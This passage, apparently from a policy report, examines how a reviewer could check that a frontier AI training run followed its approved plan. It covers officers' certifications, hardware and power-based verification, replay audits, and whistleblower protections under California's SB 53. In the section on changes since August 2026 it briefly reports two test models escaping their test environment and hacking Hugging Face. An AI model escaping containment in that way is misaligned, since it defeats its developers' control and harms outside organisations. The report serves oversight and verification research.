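The fifth item stops the company from deciding alone what counts as a departure. Without it, an executive could privately judge a change too small to mention and leave it out.

Three sub-certifications would support the officer's signature. In each, a manager would describe what their team did, since the manager may not know what the plan allowed.

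| Signatory | Statement | Attached records | What the signatory could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of data | Lists every collection of text used, and confirms that the filter ran on each one after the last addition to it | Dataset list, filter logs, results of a search for the excluded papers | Copies that the filter failed to recognise |
| Head of infrastructure | Lists every job that trained this model, on owned or rented chips, with the operations each one used | Job logs, cloud bills | A job that another team ran under an unrelated project name |
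| Head of post-training | Lists every stage after pretraining, with the hash of the weights at the start and end of each | Stage list, saved hashes | Changes made after the team handed the model over |

The hashes connect the statements, because the hash of the weights at the end of one stage should match the hash at the start of the next. The last hash should also match the one on the officer's certificate. If it does not, somebody changed the model between the last declared stage and the certificate. A short statement from the release manager, giving the hash of the copy that customers will use, would extend this check to the released product.

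This arrangement should work best at catching the extra stage of reinforcement learning. The head of post-training has no reason to hide work that seemed routine, so the list shows two stages. When the chief technology officer compares it with the plan, which allows one, the discrepancy is clear without anyone having to make an accusation, and the officer cannot honestly sign the fourth item.

With the compute overrun, the logs should add up to 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the head of infrastructure would have to falsify them or omit jobs to bring the total down to the permitted amount. That manager could miss jobs hidden under another project's name, so the officer should compare the list of jobs with the company's whole computing bill.

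The certification could be wrong even if everyone signed it honestly. If the filter missed some copies of the virology papers, the third item would be false, but the head of data and the chief technology officer would not know that when they signed.

### What "to my knowledge" changes

A company's lawyers would notice that risk and ask to qualify the certificate. The data clause could take any of three forms:

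- **Unqualified:** "No paper on the list entered the training data."
- **Qualified by knowledge:** "To my knowledge, no paper on the list entered the training data."
- **Qualified by inquiry:** "I made the checks described in item 7, and I know of no paper on the list that entered the training data."

If five papers passed through the filter unnoticed, an unqualified statement is false, but one limited to what the officer knows is true. A statement that also relies on the officer's inquiry is true only if the officer made the checks.

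Adding "to my knowledge" to a sworn statement doesn't much change the criminal risk for an officer who honestly believes that the filter worked, because perjury requires more than a mistake. It matters more for an officer who doesn't know whether the filter worked. Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An officer who never asked whether the papers were absent therefore takes a legal risk by swearing without qualification that they were. Adding "to my knowledge" largely removes that risk, which can even give officers a reason not to ask, because knowing less lets them safely sign more.

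The earlier example of a clean check shows how much a reviewer could lose by accepting a statement qualified by knowledge. If an honest officer would already know about only half of all departures, such a statement lowers a 20% probability of a departure only to about 11%, because it lets the other half through. If the officer also had to make checks that would find 60% of the departures they did not know about, only a fifth of all departures would get through, and the probability would fall to just under 5%. This improvement comes entirely from the checks, and it disappears if the officer makes them carelessly or is willing to lie.

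The reviewer could respond by banning all qualifications, but then a scrupulous officer might refuse to sign even for a run that followed the plan, because nobody can be certain that trillions of words contain no copy of a listed paper. A less scrupulous officer would treat the certificate as a formality. The reviewer would therefore learn little from either a refusal or a signature.

Section 302 suggests the compromise of allowing the qualification only where certainty is unrealistic. The officer could certify the compute total and the number of stages without qualification, because the company's records should settle both. The data clause could use the version qualified by inquiry. The statements about controls and checks would also be unqualified, since they describe what the officer personally did.

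A rule like section 304 could cover some of the remaining gap. If the excluded papers were later found in the training data because of misconduct at the company, the chief technology officer would have to repay the bonus they earned from the model, even if they hadn't known about it. That would give them a financial reason to look for problems that the wording of the certificate would otherwise let them ignore.

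## The case for putting technical verification first

To certify a training run honestly, an executive has to look at its records. The case for technical verification is that the reviewer should examine those records too and, where possible, collect their own.

Employees may keep quiet because they are afraid, because they like their colleagues, or because they have forgotten. None of this affects a power meter. A meter can also cover the whole run, and it works equally well however few people know of a departure from the plan.

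Technical evidence can also confirm that a run followed its plan. When no employee reports a departure from it, the reviewer learns only that nobody spoke. But if the reviewer reruns a randomly chosen part of the training with the declared code and data and gets the declared result, that is direct evidence that this part happened as described. A reviewer who wants more assurance can rerun more parts, but nobody can increase the number of honest witnesses. Harack and colleagues, who doubt the value of evidence from staff when the stakes are high, build their main proposals around hardware.

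The main objection is that the technology is immature. Baker and colleagues made this judgment about the chip and sensor layers in July 2025. Several groups have since tested parts of these layers, mostly in the second half of 2026.

### Records made by the chips

AI chips could record what they do, which a reviewer using any other method has to infer from outside the chips. Baker and colleagues describe chips that run only approved system software and sign a certificate for each piece of work, linking a set of weights to the code and data that produced it. With a complete set of certificates for the fictional run, the reviewer could add up the operations, count the reinforcement learning stages and search the certified data for the virology papers.

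The reviewer would have to trust the chips' security, which has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Scale is another obstacle because a frontier run uses thousands of chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that the H100's protected mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

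### Traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange the adjustments each has calculated. A network tap, a device on the connections between the chips, could log a random sample of this traffic for the reviewer to compare with what the declared code should produce. In the fictional run, a tap could show that training continued after the declared end date or that the chips were doing undeclared work.

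A network tap has to be inside the cluster because, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, the distinctive traffic of training stays on the internal network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering and leaving a data centre. The device could expose the results of undeclared work as they leave, but it would not directly prevent the work, so the paper suggests adding taps inside.

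Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all communication between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. The developer would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. They list both the taps and the analysis of the taps' logs as open research problems.

### Power use

Power measurement is more developed. In each step of training, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so a large run's electricity use rises and falls about once a second.

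In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, *inference* (using a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The chip reports its own power use too, but the operator controls the software that reports it, so a reviewer cannot rely on those figures alone.

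Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. A detector that had not seen the disguise being tested still caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an added rule.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes a different approach. Its monitor learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 running a model with 168 million weights. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if the recordings of declared work are not complete and genuine, the monitor can miss training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

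Extending this from one chip to a frontier cluster would not be easy. If each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed, the fictional run would need about 87,000 chips for 100 days. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean nearly 10,000 an hour across the cluster. However, that rate is estimated from a single alarm, which is weak evidence, and a reviewer could ignore alarms that did not appear on many chips at once.

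A meter for the whole building would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this idea on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of power readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective concealment tested, it still detected at least 87% of runs from a full day of readings. But the paper does not test the method on a real data centre, and because the method detects a regular cycle in power use, other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

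For the fictional run, a meter would be most useful for showing when training took place. If the developer declared that training ended on day 100 and that the cluster then served customers, sixty more days of the training cycle would contradict that declaration. The meter would be less useful if the developer had openly moved on to training another model, because the cycle does not show which model the chips are training.

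### Re-running parts of the training

A reviewer who cannot repeat the whole run could repeat a sample of it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes how this could work when a client pays another company to fine-tune a model. They register the starting model and the settings before training. The company records its work during training, then seals the record. The auditor then chooses steps at random, repeats them from a saved copy of the model, and compares the results. Because the auditor chooses after the record is sealed, the company cannot know which steps will be checked until it is too late to change the record.

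The closest analogue to an approved plan comes from Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*. A scientist publishes a "blueprint" before training, which fixes the data, the model's design, the settings and the procedure. Another scientist later checks the run against it, partly by repeating segments. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier repeats *k* segments at random, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is at least

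1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If 5% of the segments are false, sampling ten gives a 40% chance of finding at least one, and sampling 59 gives a 95% chance. The number of samples needed depends on the share of false segments, not on the length of the run, so the method suits very large runs. In tests, the full scheme wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. But the tested models had at most 500,000 weights, and the scheme also requires the verifier to train a comparison model, which would be far too expensive for a frontier model.

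In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested verification software on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At every update, the software adds fingerprints of the weights and the data to a tamper-evident record, and it repeats 1% of the updates as a check. It almost always detected added, removed or swapped text when there was enough of it to poison a model, and it lengthened training by at most 19%. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a small protected program that runs alongside the training.

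This design addresses two of the fictional departures. A verifier with access to the training data can check that particular texts, such as the virology papers, were absent. The verifier also checks that the finished weights appear in the record, so extra training after the record closed would produce a mismatch.

Sampling works less well for small changes. Suppose the reviewer repeats 1% of the updates, and repeating an update always exposes false data. A change that affected 1,000 updates would go undetected less than once in 20,000 cases, but one that affected only five would go undetected 95% of the time. Checking the fictional run at this rate would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of the compute used to train GPT-4.

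Even an honest repeat of a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips add them up in different orders, so small differences accumulate. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *OPEN-1B* by fixing the order of every calculation. At the company Gensyn, they trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for 29.5 days. Outsiders can repeat any step of this pretraining run on ordinary computers and get a bit-for-bit identical result.

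Training OPEN-1B took about five times as long as it would have with standard software. At that rate, a 100-day run would take 500 days. The fictional run is also nearly 80,000 times larger than OPEN-1B, if we estimate OPEN-1B's computation at the customary six operations per weight per token. Gensyn also published all the data and the training code, which a frontier developer would be reluctant to do. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, secured by both sides, where a reviewer's tests could run on secret data without either side seeing the other's material.

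*Zero-knowledge proofs* could avoid this disclosure altogether, because they let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. But the proofs are slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 100-day run on the same hardware would take more than 270 years. *OVIG* (2026) likewise finds current proof systems too resource-intensive and difficult for routine large-model training.

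### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues give the most hopeful timetable. They conclude that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort, or perhaps only a few, would make it possible. External devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power, although some existing chips have useful ones.

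This forecast is for a harder problem than the reviewer's. Harack and colleagues allow for rival states, military secrets and training spread over many small data centres. A regulator checking one declared run in its own country could use legal powers to demand access. Scher and Thiergart think that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often substitute for them.

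The forecast also depends on political will. Without it, Harack and colleagues expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping errors small might require a sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean installing millions of devices. The 2026 experiments support optimism about how quickly researchers can build sensors and replay software, but they have not shown that either works on a frontier cluster.

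### What a reviewer could detect today

The reviewer would have the best chance of detecting the compute overrun. With access to the site, they could count the chips, install a meter and check the dates of the run. They could only do this at sites they knew about, and converting chip time into operations is imprecise. In Donaghy and colleagues' tests, standard training software ran at 41% of the chips' full speed on eight chips but only 27% on 48, where communication between chips took up more of the time. The same number of chip-hours can therefore represent about 50% more operations in one run than in another. A reviewer who knew only the chip-hours could struggle to tell a 60% overrun from an inefficient run. Rerunning a short segment of the training on the developer's own cluster would help by showing how fast the code runs.

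If the plan had required the developer to deposit a hash of the weights as soon as the approved stage ended, the reviewer could detect the extra stage of reinforcement learning by comparing hashes. A mismatch might be harmless, because developers often convert weights to a more compact number format before release. The reviewer would therefore also need to repeat any declared conversion. Without the deposit, detection would be much harder. The two studies that used current sensors did not record reinforcement learning, in which the model spends part of the time producing answers, so their error rates may not apply to it.

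No current method could reliably detect the virology papers at frontier scale. Training on a few thousand papers would not visibly change power use. A reviewer with access to the declared dataset could search it and might find copies that the developer's filter had missed. That would catch some honest mistakes, but it would not show that the developer had trained the model only on that dataset. Liu and Sharma's method can show this, but they have tested it only on models with up to 2 billion weights.

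### What "weak technical evidence" means in late 2026

A reviewer in late 2026 would have plenty of records, but nearly all of them would come from the developer: job logs, cloud bills, dataset lists and saved hashes. The reviewer might also visit the site and use a power meter. The better verification methods have low error rates, but those results come from single chips, simulations and small models.

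Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance of a compute overrun, and then a meter on the building shows nothing unusual. If the meter would miss only 4% of overruns, as in the simulation without concealment, the probability falls to about 1%. If the reviewer thinks a real meter, which covers only the known site, would miss half of all overruns, the probability falls only to about 11%.

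## Which departures an employee can lawfully report

Because the technical evidence is so limited, the reviewer may need an employee to reveal a departure from the plan. That employee has probably signed a confidentiality agreement and could lose their job for speaking. A disclosure is *protected* if the law stops the employer from forbidding or punishing it. The most important law is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, because most leading American developers are based in the state. SB 53 does not mention approved training plans, so it protects a report of a departure only if the departure also breaks a law or creates one of the dangers that SB 53 describes.

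### Two kinds of protected report

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law would therefore cover the fictional company from the day its run began. Many of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. We assume that the fictional company is one of these and that its staff work in California.

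Employees can then make two kinds of protected report, under different sections of the state's Labor Code.

| | Breach of law (section 1102.5) | Catastrophic danger (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| What they must have reasonable cause to believe | The company has broken a law, including SB 53 | The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk |
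| Who can receive the report | Any government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

Section 1102.5 is much older than SB 53 and applies to every industry. SB 53 added section 1107.1, which also lets covered employees report breaches of SB 53.

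A *covered employee* is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some thefts of model weights. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition unclear. It could be read to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. At the fictional company, someone who tests whether the model can help make a pathogen would be covered on either reading, and an engineer who restarts failed jobs probably would not. The engineer who wrote the virology filter could argue that the filter exists to manage a biological risk, but a court might disagree.

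A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. The risk from a model that threatened hundreds of lives at different times might not qualify either, because there would be no single incident.

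Few people who see a departure from a training plan will be able to show a danger on that scale, and many will not be covered employees. The older protection for reporting a breach of law is therefore more useful to the reviewer. SB 53 strengthens it by placing new legal duties on developers, since employees can report breaches of those duties too.

### Promises and statements that bind the company

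A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists the topics, such as risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance, but the company decides what to promise. If it breaks a promise, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue.

One advantage of the framework over an approved plan is that employees can read it online and compare it with what they see at work. But a company may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and might well redact a list of dangerous virology papers. The company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that wanted to exceed a compute limit in its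 framework could raise the limit first.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about compliance with their frameworks. It appears to cover what a company tells a reviewer in private, because it is not limited to published statements.

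Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework. A company could therefore breach that duty by accident without committing a second breach when it states, reasonably and in good faith, that it complied.

### The compute overrun

SB 53 sets no limit on compute, so the fictional developer would not break this law if it departed from its plan and openly declared that it had used 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Falsely declaring 3 × 10²⁶ might not break it either, because the report a developer must publish when it releases a model need not mention compute, and a wrong total is not necessarily a false statement about catastrophic risk.

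The framework could change that by requiring, for example, new safety tests after every 50% increase over the planned compute. A 60% overrun would then trigger the tests, and skipping them would be a breach. An infrastructure engineer who knew the company had skipped them could report it to the Attorney General or any other government agency, whether or not the engineer was a covered employee.

If the reviewer were a federal agency, knowingly giving it a materially false total would probably violate the general federal law against false statements to the government, and any employee could then report the lie. Employees would still have no protected way to report an overrun that the company had admitted.

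### The virology papers

An employee has the best chance of showing a catastrophic danger with the virology papers, because SB 53 specifically mentions expert-level help with biological weapons. Suppose a safety evaluator finds that the model gives far better advice on making a pathogen than its predecessor did, then learns that the training data contained the excluded papers. The evaluator could report this to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

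The company could point out that SB 53 does not count risks from information that a model outputs if people can find it in substantially similar form elsewhere, and that these papers are published. The evaluator could answer that the danger comes from the model's skill in applying the papers, not from its ability to repeat them. Without a worrying test result, the presence of the papers alone would probably not be enough.

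Reporting a breach of law would be simpler if the departure made a promise in the framework false. "We filter pathogen research from our training data" would be false if the company had skipped the filter, but perhaps not if the filter ran and missed some copies. "Our training data contain none of the listed papers" would be false in both cases. This stricter wording would let a data engineer report an honest mistake, but a cautious company would avoid such a promise.

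### The extra stage of reinforcement learning

SB 53 does not limit how many stages of reinforcement learning a developer may run, but the developer could still break the law in what it publishes afterwards. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If evaluators tested the model before the second stage and the company presented their results as describing the released model, that statement could be materially misleading.

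A post-training engineer or an evaluator could report the misleading statement as a breach of law. But each may know only some of the relevant facts, and neither would have reasonable cause to suspect a breach until they shared what they knew.

The engineer learns of the extra stage during training, but the company makes its misleading statement only at release. A report during training would be more useful to the reviewer, but it might describe something that does not yet break any law.

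### Where an employee can take a report

Whether a report is protected may depend on who receives it. If the reviewer is a state agency, any employee can tell it about a breach of law. But a covered employee who wants to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law must go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI notes the same gap for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports but is not on the list of recipients for employees' reports of catastrophic danger. A federal reviewer could receive both kinds of employee report. A private reviewer is on neither list, so an employee who reported to an outside auditor might have no protection.

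Going to the press is riskier still, because SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Luskin (2025) adds in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

The law restricts the contracts that companies can use to keep staff quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). SB 53 would not let a company use such a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report, but it does not clearly free anyone to criticise the company in public.

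Employees can also report internally. A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

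This channel, like the complaints channel under Sarbanes-Oxley, would make it harder for an executive who signs a certificate to claim ignorance. But the company would not have to pass the reports on to the reviewer.

An anonymous report may also be traced to its author. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to do this, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" the allegation. For example, an evaluator might suspect an extra training stage only because the released model writes a little differently. They could properly report that suspicion, but might have no legal claim if the company identified them and dismissed them for it.

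### Contractors and retaliation

Neither section of the Labor Code covers contractors, although a court might treat a full-time contractor on a long engagement as an employee. This omission is serious because developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, object that legislators removed protection for outside evaluation organisations shortly before passing the bill. A non-disclosure agreement could forbid an outside evaluator from reporting that the company had released a different version from the one they tested.

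The state's penalty for retaliation is also small, at most $10,000 per violation. That is a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. A company with just enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

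Luskin complains that SB 53 does not specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and expects long disputes over what an employee can recover. LawAI is more optimistic because it reads the law as extending the Labor Code's existing remedies. The text supports LawAI's reading, since the new remedies are in addition to those in other state laws, but an employee may still have to go to court to find out how much they can recover.

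### Partial success or illusion

LawAI judges SB 53's whistleblower provisions a partial success. It approves of them mainly because employees can now tell the authorities when a developer breaks its safety framework, misleads people about catastrophic risk or fails to report a serious incident. Before SB 53, such conduct mostly did not break California law, so section 1102.5 did not protect people who reported it.

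Others think the law gives a false impression of safety. San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments narrowed the protected group from employees, contractors, officers and board members to covered employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the outlet that the aim was to balance public safety against companies' fears for their trade secrets. Luskin concludes that the qualifications make the law "all but unusable for whistleblowers".

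The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators amended the bill to restrict the anonymous channel to covered employees but widen the subjects they could raise there. An earlier version included false statements about managing catastrophic risk, while the final law includes any breach of SB 53.

An employee responsible for preventing critical safety incidents can report a danger before an incident happens, and any employee can report a breach of the framework even if it endangers nobody. San Francisco Public Press also argues that employees are usually protected only after somebody has been hurt, which seems to be a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but the definition determines which employees are covered, not what they can report.

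The critics are right about contractors and the high threshold for catastrophic risk, but they give too little weight to section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for employees it does not cover. Neither side solves a more basic problem for the reviewer, which is that an employee may have excellent evidence of a departure from the plan and find that the departure was legal.

### Other laws and bills

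New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that also cover safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Both laws take effect in January 2027. Employees in both states can also rely on general whistleblower laws broader than California's.

New York protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to LawAI, that can mean significant harm to a single person, and the protection extends to contractors. Illinois uses a similar test but requires a good-faith belief, according to a separate LawAI commentary. Under either standard, an evaluator worried about the virology papers would not have to predict more than 50 casualties. The compute overrun and the extra stage would still be hard to report, because neither is obviously dangerous in itself.

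The EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports that a company has broken the Act. The directive covers contractors, and LawAI notes that it also protects family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. Ganz and Koch report that the EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and they suggest that Americans might use it if no expert body at home will listen. But European law may do little to stop an American company from dismissing an engineer in California.

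The AI Act comes closer than SB 53 to making the compute figure reportable. Developers of general-purpose models must document the training process, including the computing resources used, and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. Falsifying the compute total could therefore be a breach even without any link to catastrophic risk, but using more compute than planned would not be.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report breaches of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Luskin notes that it would cover former employees and independent contractors, and that it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

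In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress routinely passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also welcome the whistleblower provisions in the Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, but have more reservations about them. They think the proposals get most things right, including protecting both internal and external reports and banning clauses that force employees into private arbitration.

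All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. They would help an employee who feared that a departure was dangerous, but none is designed for an employee who knows only that the company changed an approved training run.

### Changes and enforcement since August 2026

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company did so voluntarily. On 21 August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would close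 the gap revealed by the hack, but would not require anyone to follow a training plan.

California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since then. The Legislature's session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) instead lists new laws on independent AI auditing among the session's main results. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has called its failure to cover the hack a mistake.

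California may make a larger change by setting new safety standards, which could make departures reportable if they required developers to follow a training plan. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment (Office of the Governor, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

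Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often employees have used SB 53. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised and aggregated summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary will leave out reports that employees made only inside their companies.

The Attorney General's office, which receives employees' reports, has shown that it is willing to take a large developer to court. In late September, it subpoenaed OpenAI during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 15 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit provides little evidence of how well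 the whistleblower rules work, because the hack came to light through OpenAI's own disclosure.

### The smallest change that would work

Without any new law, the reviewer could refuse to approve a plan unless the developer's published framework included a promise to follow it. A departure would then breach the framework, and any employee could report it. But the developer could later withdraw the promise by revising the framework, and the arrangement would not bind a company with less than $500 million in revenue.

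A more secure solution would take one sentence in the chapter of California's Business and Professions Code that contains SB 53's duties for developers:

> A frontier developer whose training plan a reviewer has approved shall comply with that plan in every material respect.

Any material departure would then be a breach of law. The infrastructure engineer could report the compute overrun to the Attorney General or a state reviewer, even if the company had openly admitted it. The post-training engineer could report the second stage during training, without waiting for a misleading statement. A data engineer could report the virology papers even if the company had included them by accident, and would not have to estimate how many people they might endanger.

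The sentence has to go in that chapter. If legislators instead added departures to the list of dangers in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, only covered employees could report them, which would exclude many of the engineers most likely to notice them. In either case, protecting contractors would require a separate amendment. Imposing fines for departures would also require one, because departing from an approved plan is not among the breaches that carry SB 53's $1 million penalty.

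## Whether insiders who know of wrongdoing speak, and how soon

Even where the law protects a report, an employee has to decide to make one. Nobody has measured how often people who see a departure from the approved plan in an AI training run report it, or how long they take. The best evidence comes from fraud and other wrongdoing in older industries, and most of it starts from cases that somebody eventually exposed.

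### Thirty people who spoke

Beri and Baker studied past whistleblowers to learn how an AI whistleblower programme should work. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. Where their sources left some cases unclear, they give a range instead of a single percentage.

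At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of them first reported to someone inside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had reported outside it, often after earlier attempts had failed.

The wrongdoing itself usually lasted much longer than a year. In the 19 cases where it was ongoing and had a known end date, the median duration was three years and the mean about seven. Two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. Insiders may still have reported quickly, because a person can discover wrongdoing years after it began and report it years before anyone stops it.

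Both delays would matter to the reviewer, because the fictional run takes about 100 days and the company might release the model a few months later. An employee who reported the extra stage of reinforcement learning after eleven months would count as quick in this study, but customers might have been using the model for most of that time.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and four received death threats. Speaking hurt the careers of about half, although at least 17% ended up better off. Before they spoke, at least 43% had feared retaliation and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

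At least 87% of the insiders in Beri and Baker's cases seemed to have a moral motive, often mixed with others such as a grudge (at least 33%) or money (27%). Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to guard against flattering self-descriptions, but motives are hard to judge from press reports. If their finding is right, the reviewer should expect fewer reports of departures from the approved plan that look harmless. An engineer who regards a second stage of reinforcement learning as routine polishing has no moral reason to risk a career by reporting it. The virology papers might trouble someone's conscience more, but perhaps only three people would know about them.

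### Why these cases cannot give a reporting rate

The first finding means that, of the people who reported wrongdoing, two-thirds did so within a year. It doesn't measure what share of the people who knew of wrongdoing reported it, because Beri and Baker's dataset includes only those who did. If 30 people had reported wrongdoing like this, the dataset would be the same whether 40 people had known of it, a reporting rate of 75%, or 3,000 had, a rate of 1%.

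The selection also makes whistleblowers look faster than they are, because it leaves out people who have not reported yet, such as someone who discovered a fraud in 2015 and will report it in 2035.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only successful reports. They tried to compensate by noting what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent, but this information was too sparse to publish. Their cases are also unusually famous, which probably helps explain why only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. With only 30 cases, a result of 20 in 30 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 49% to 81%, even if the cases perfectly represented notable whistleblowers.

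To estimate a reporting rate, a researcher would have to start with cases of wrongdoing, identify the employees who knew, and count those who spoke. No study here does all three, but research on corporate fraud comes closer.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

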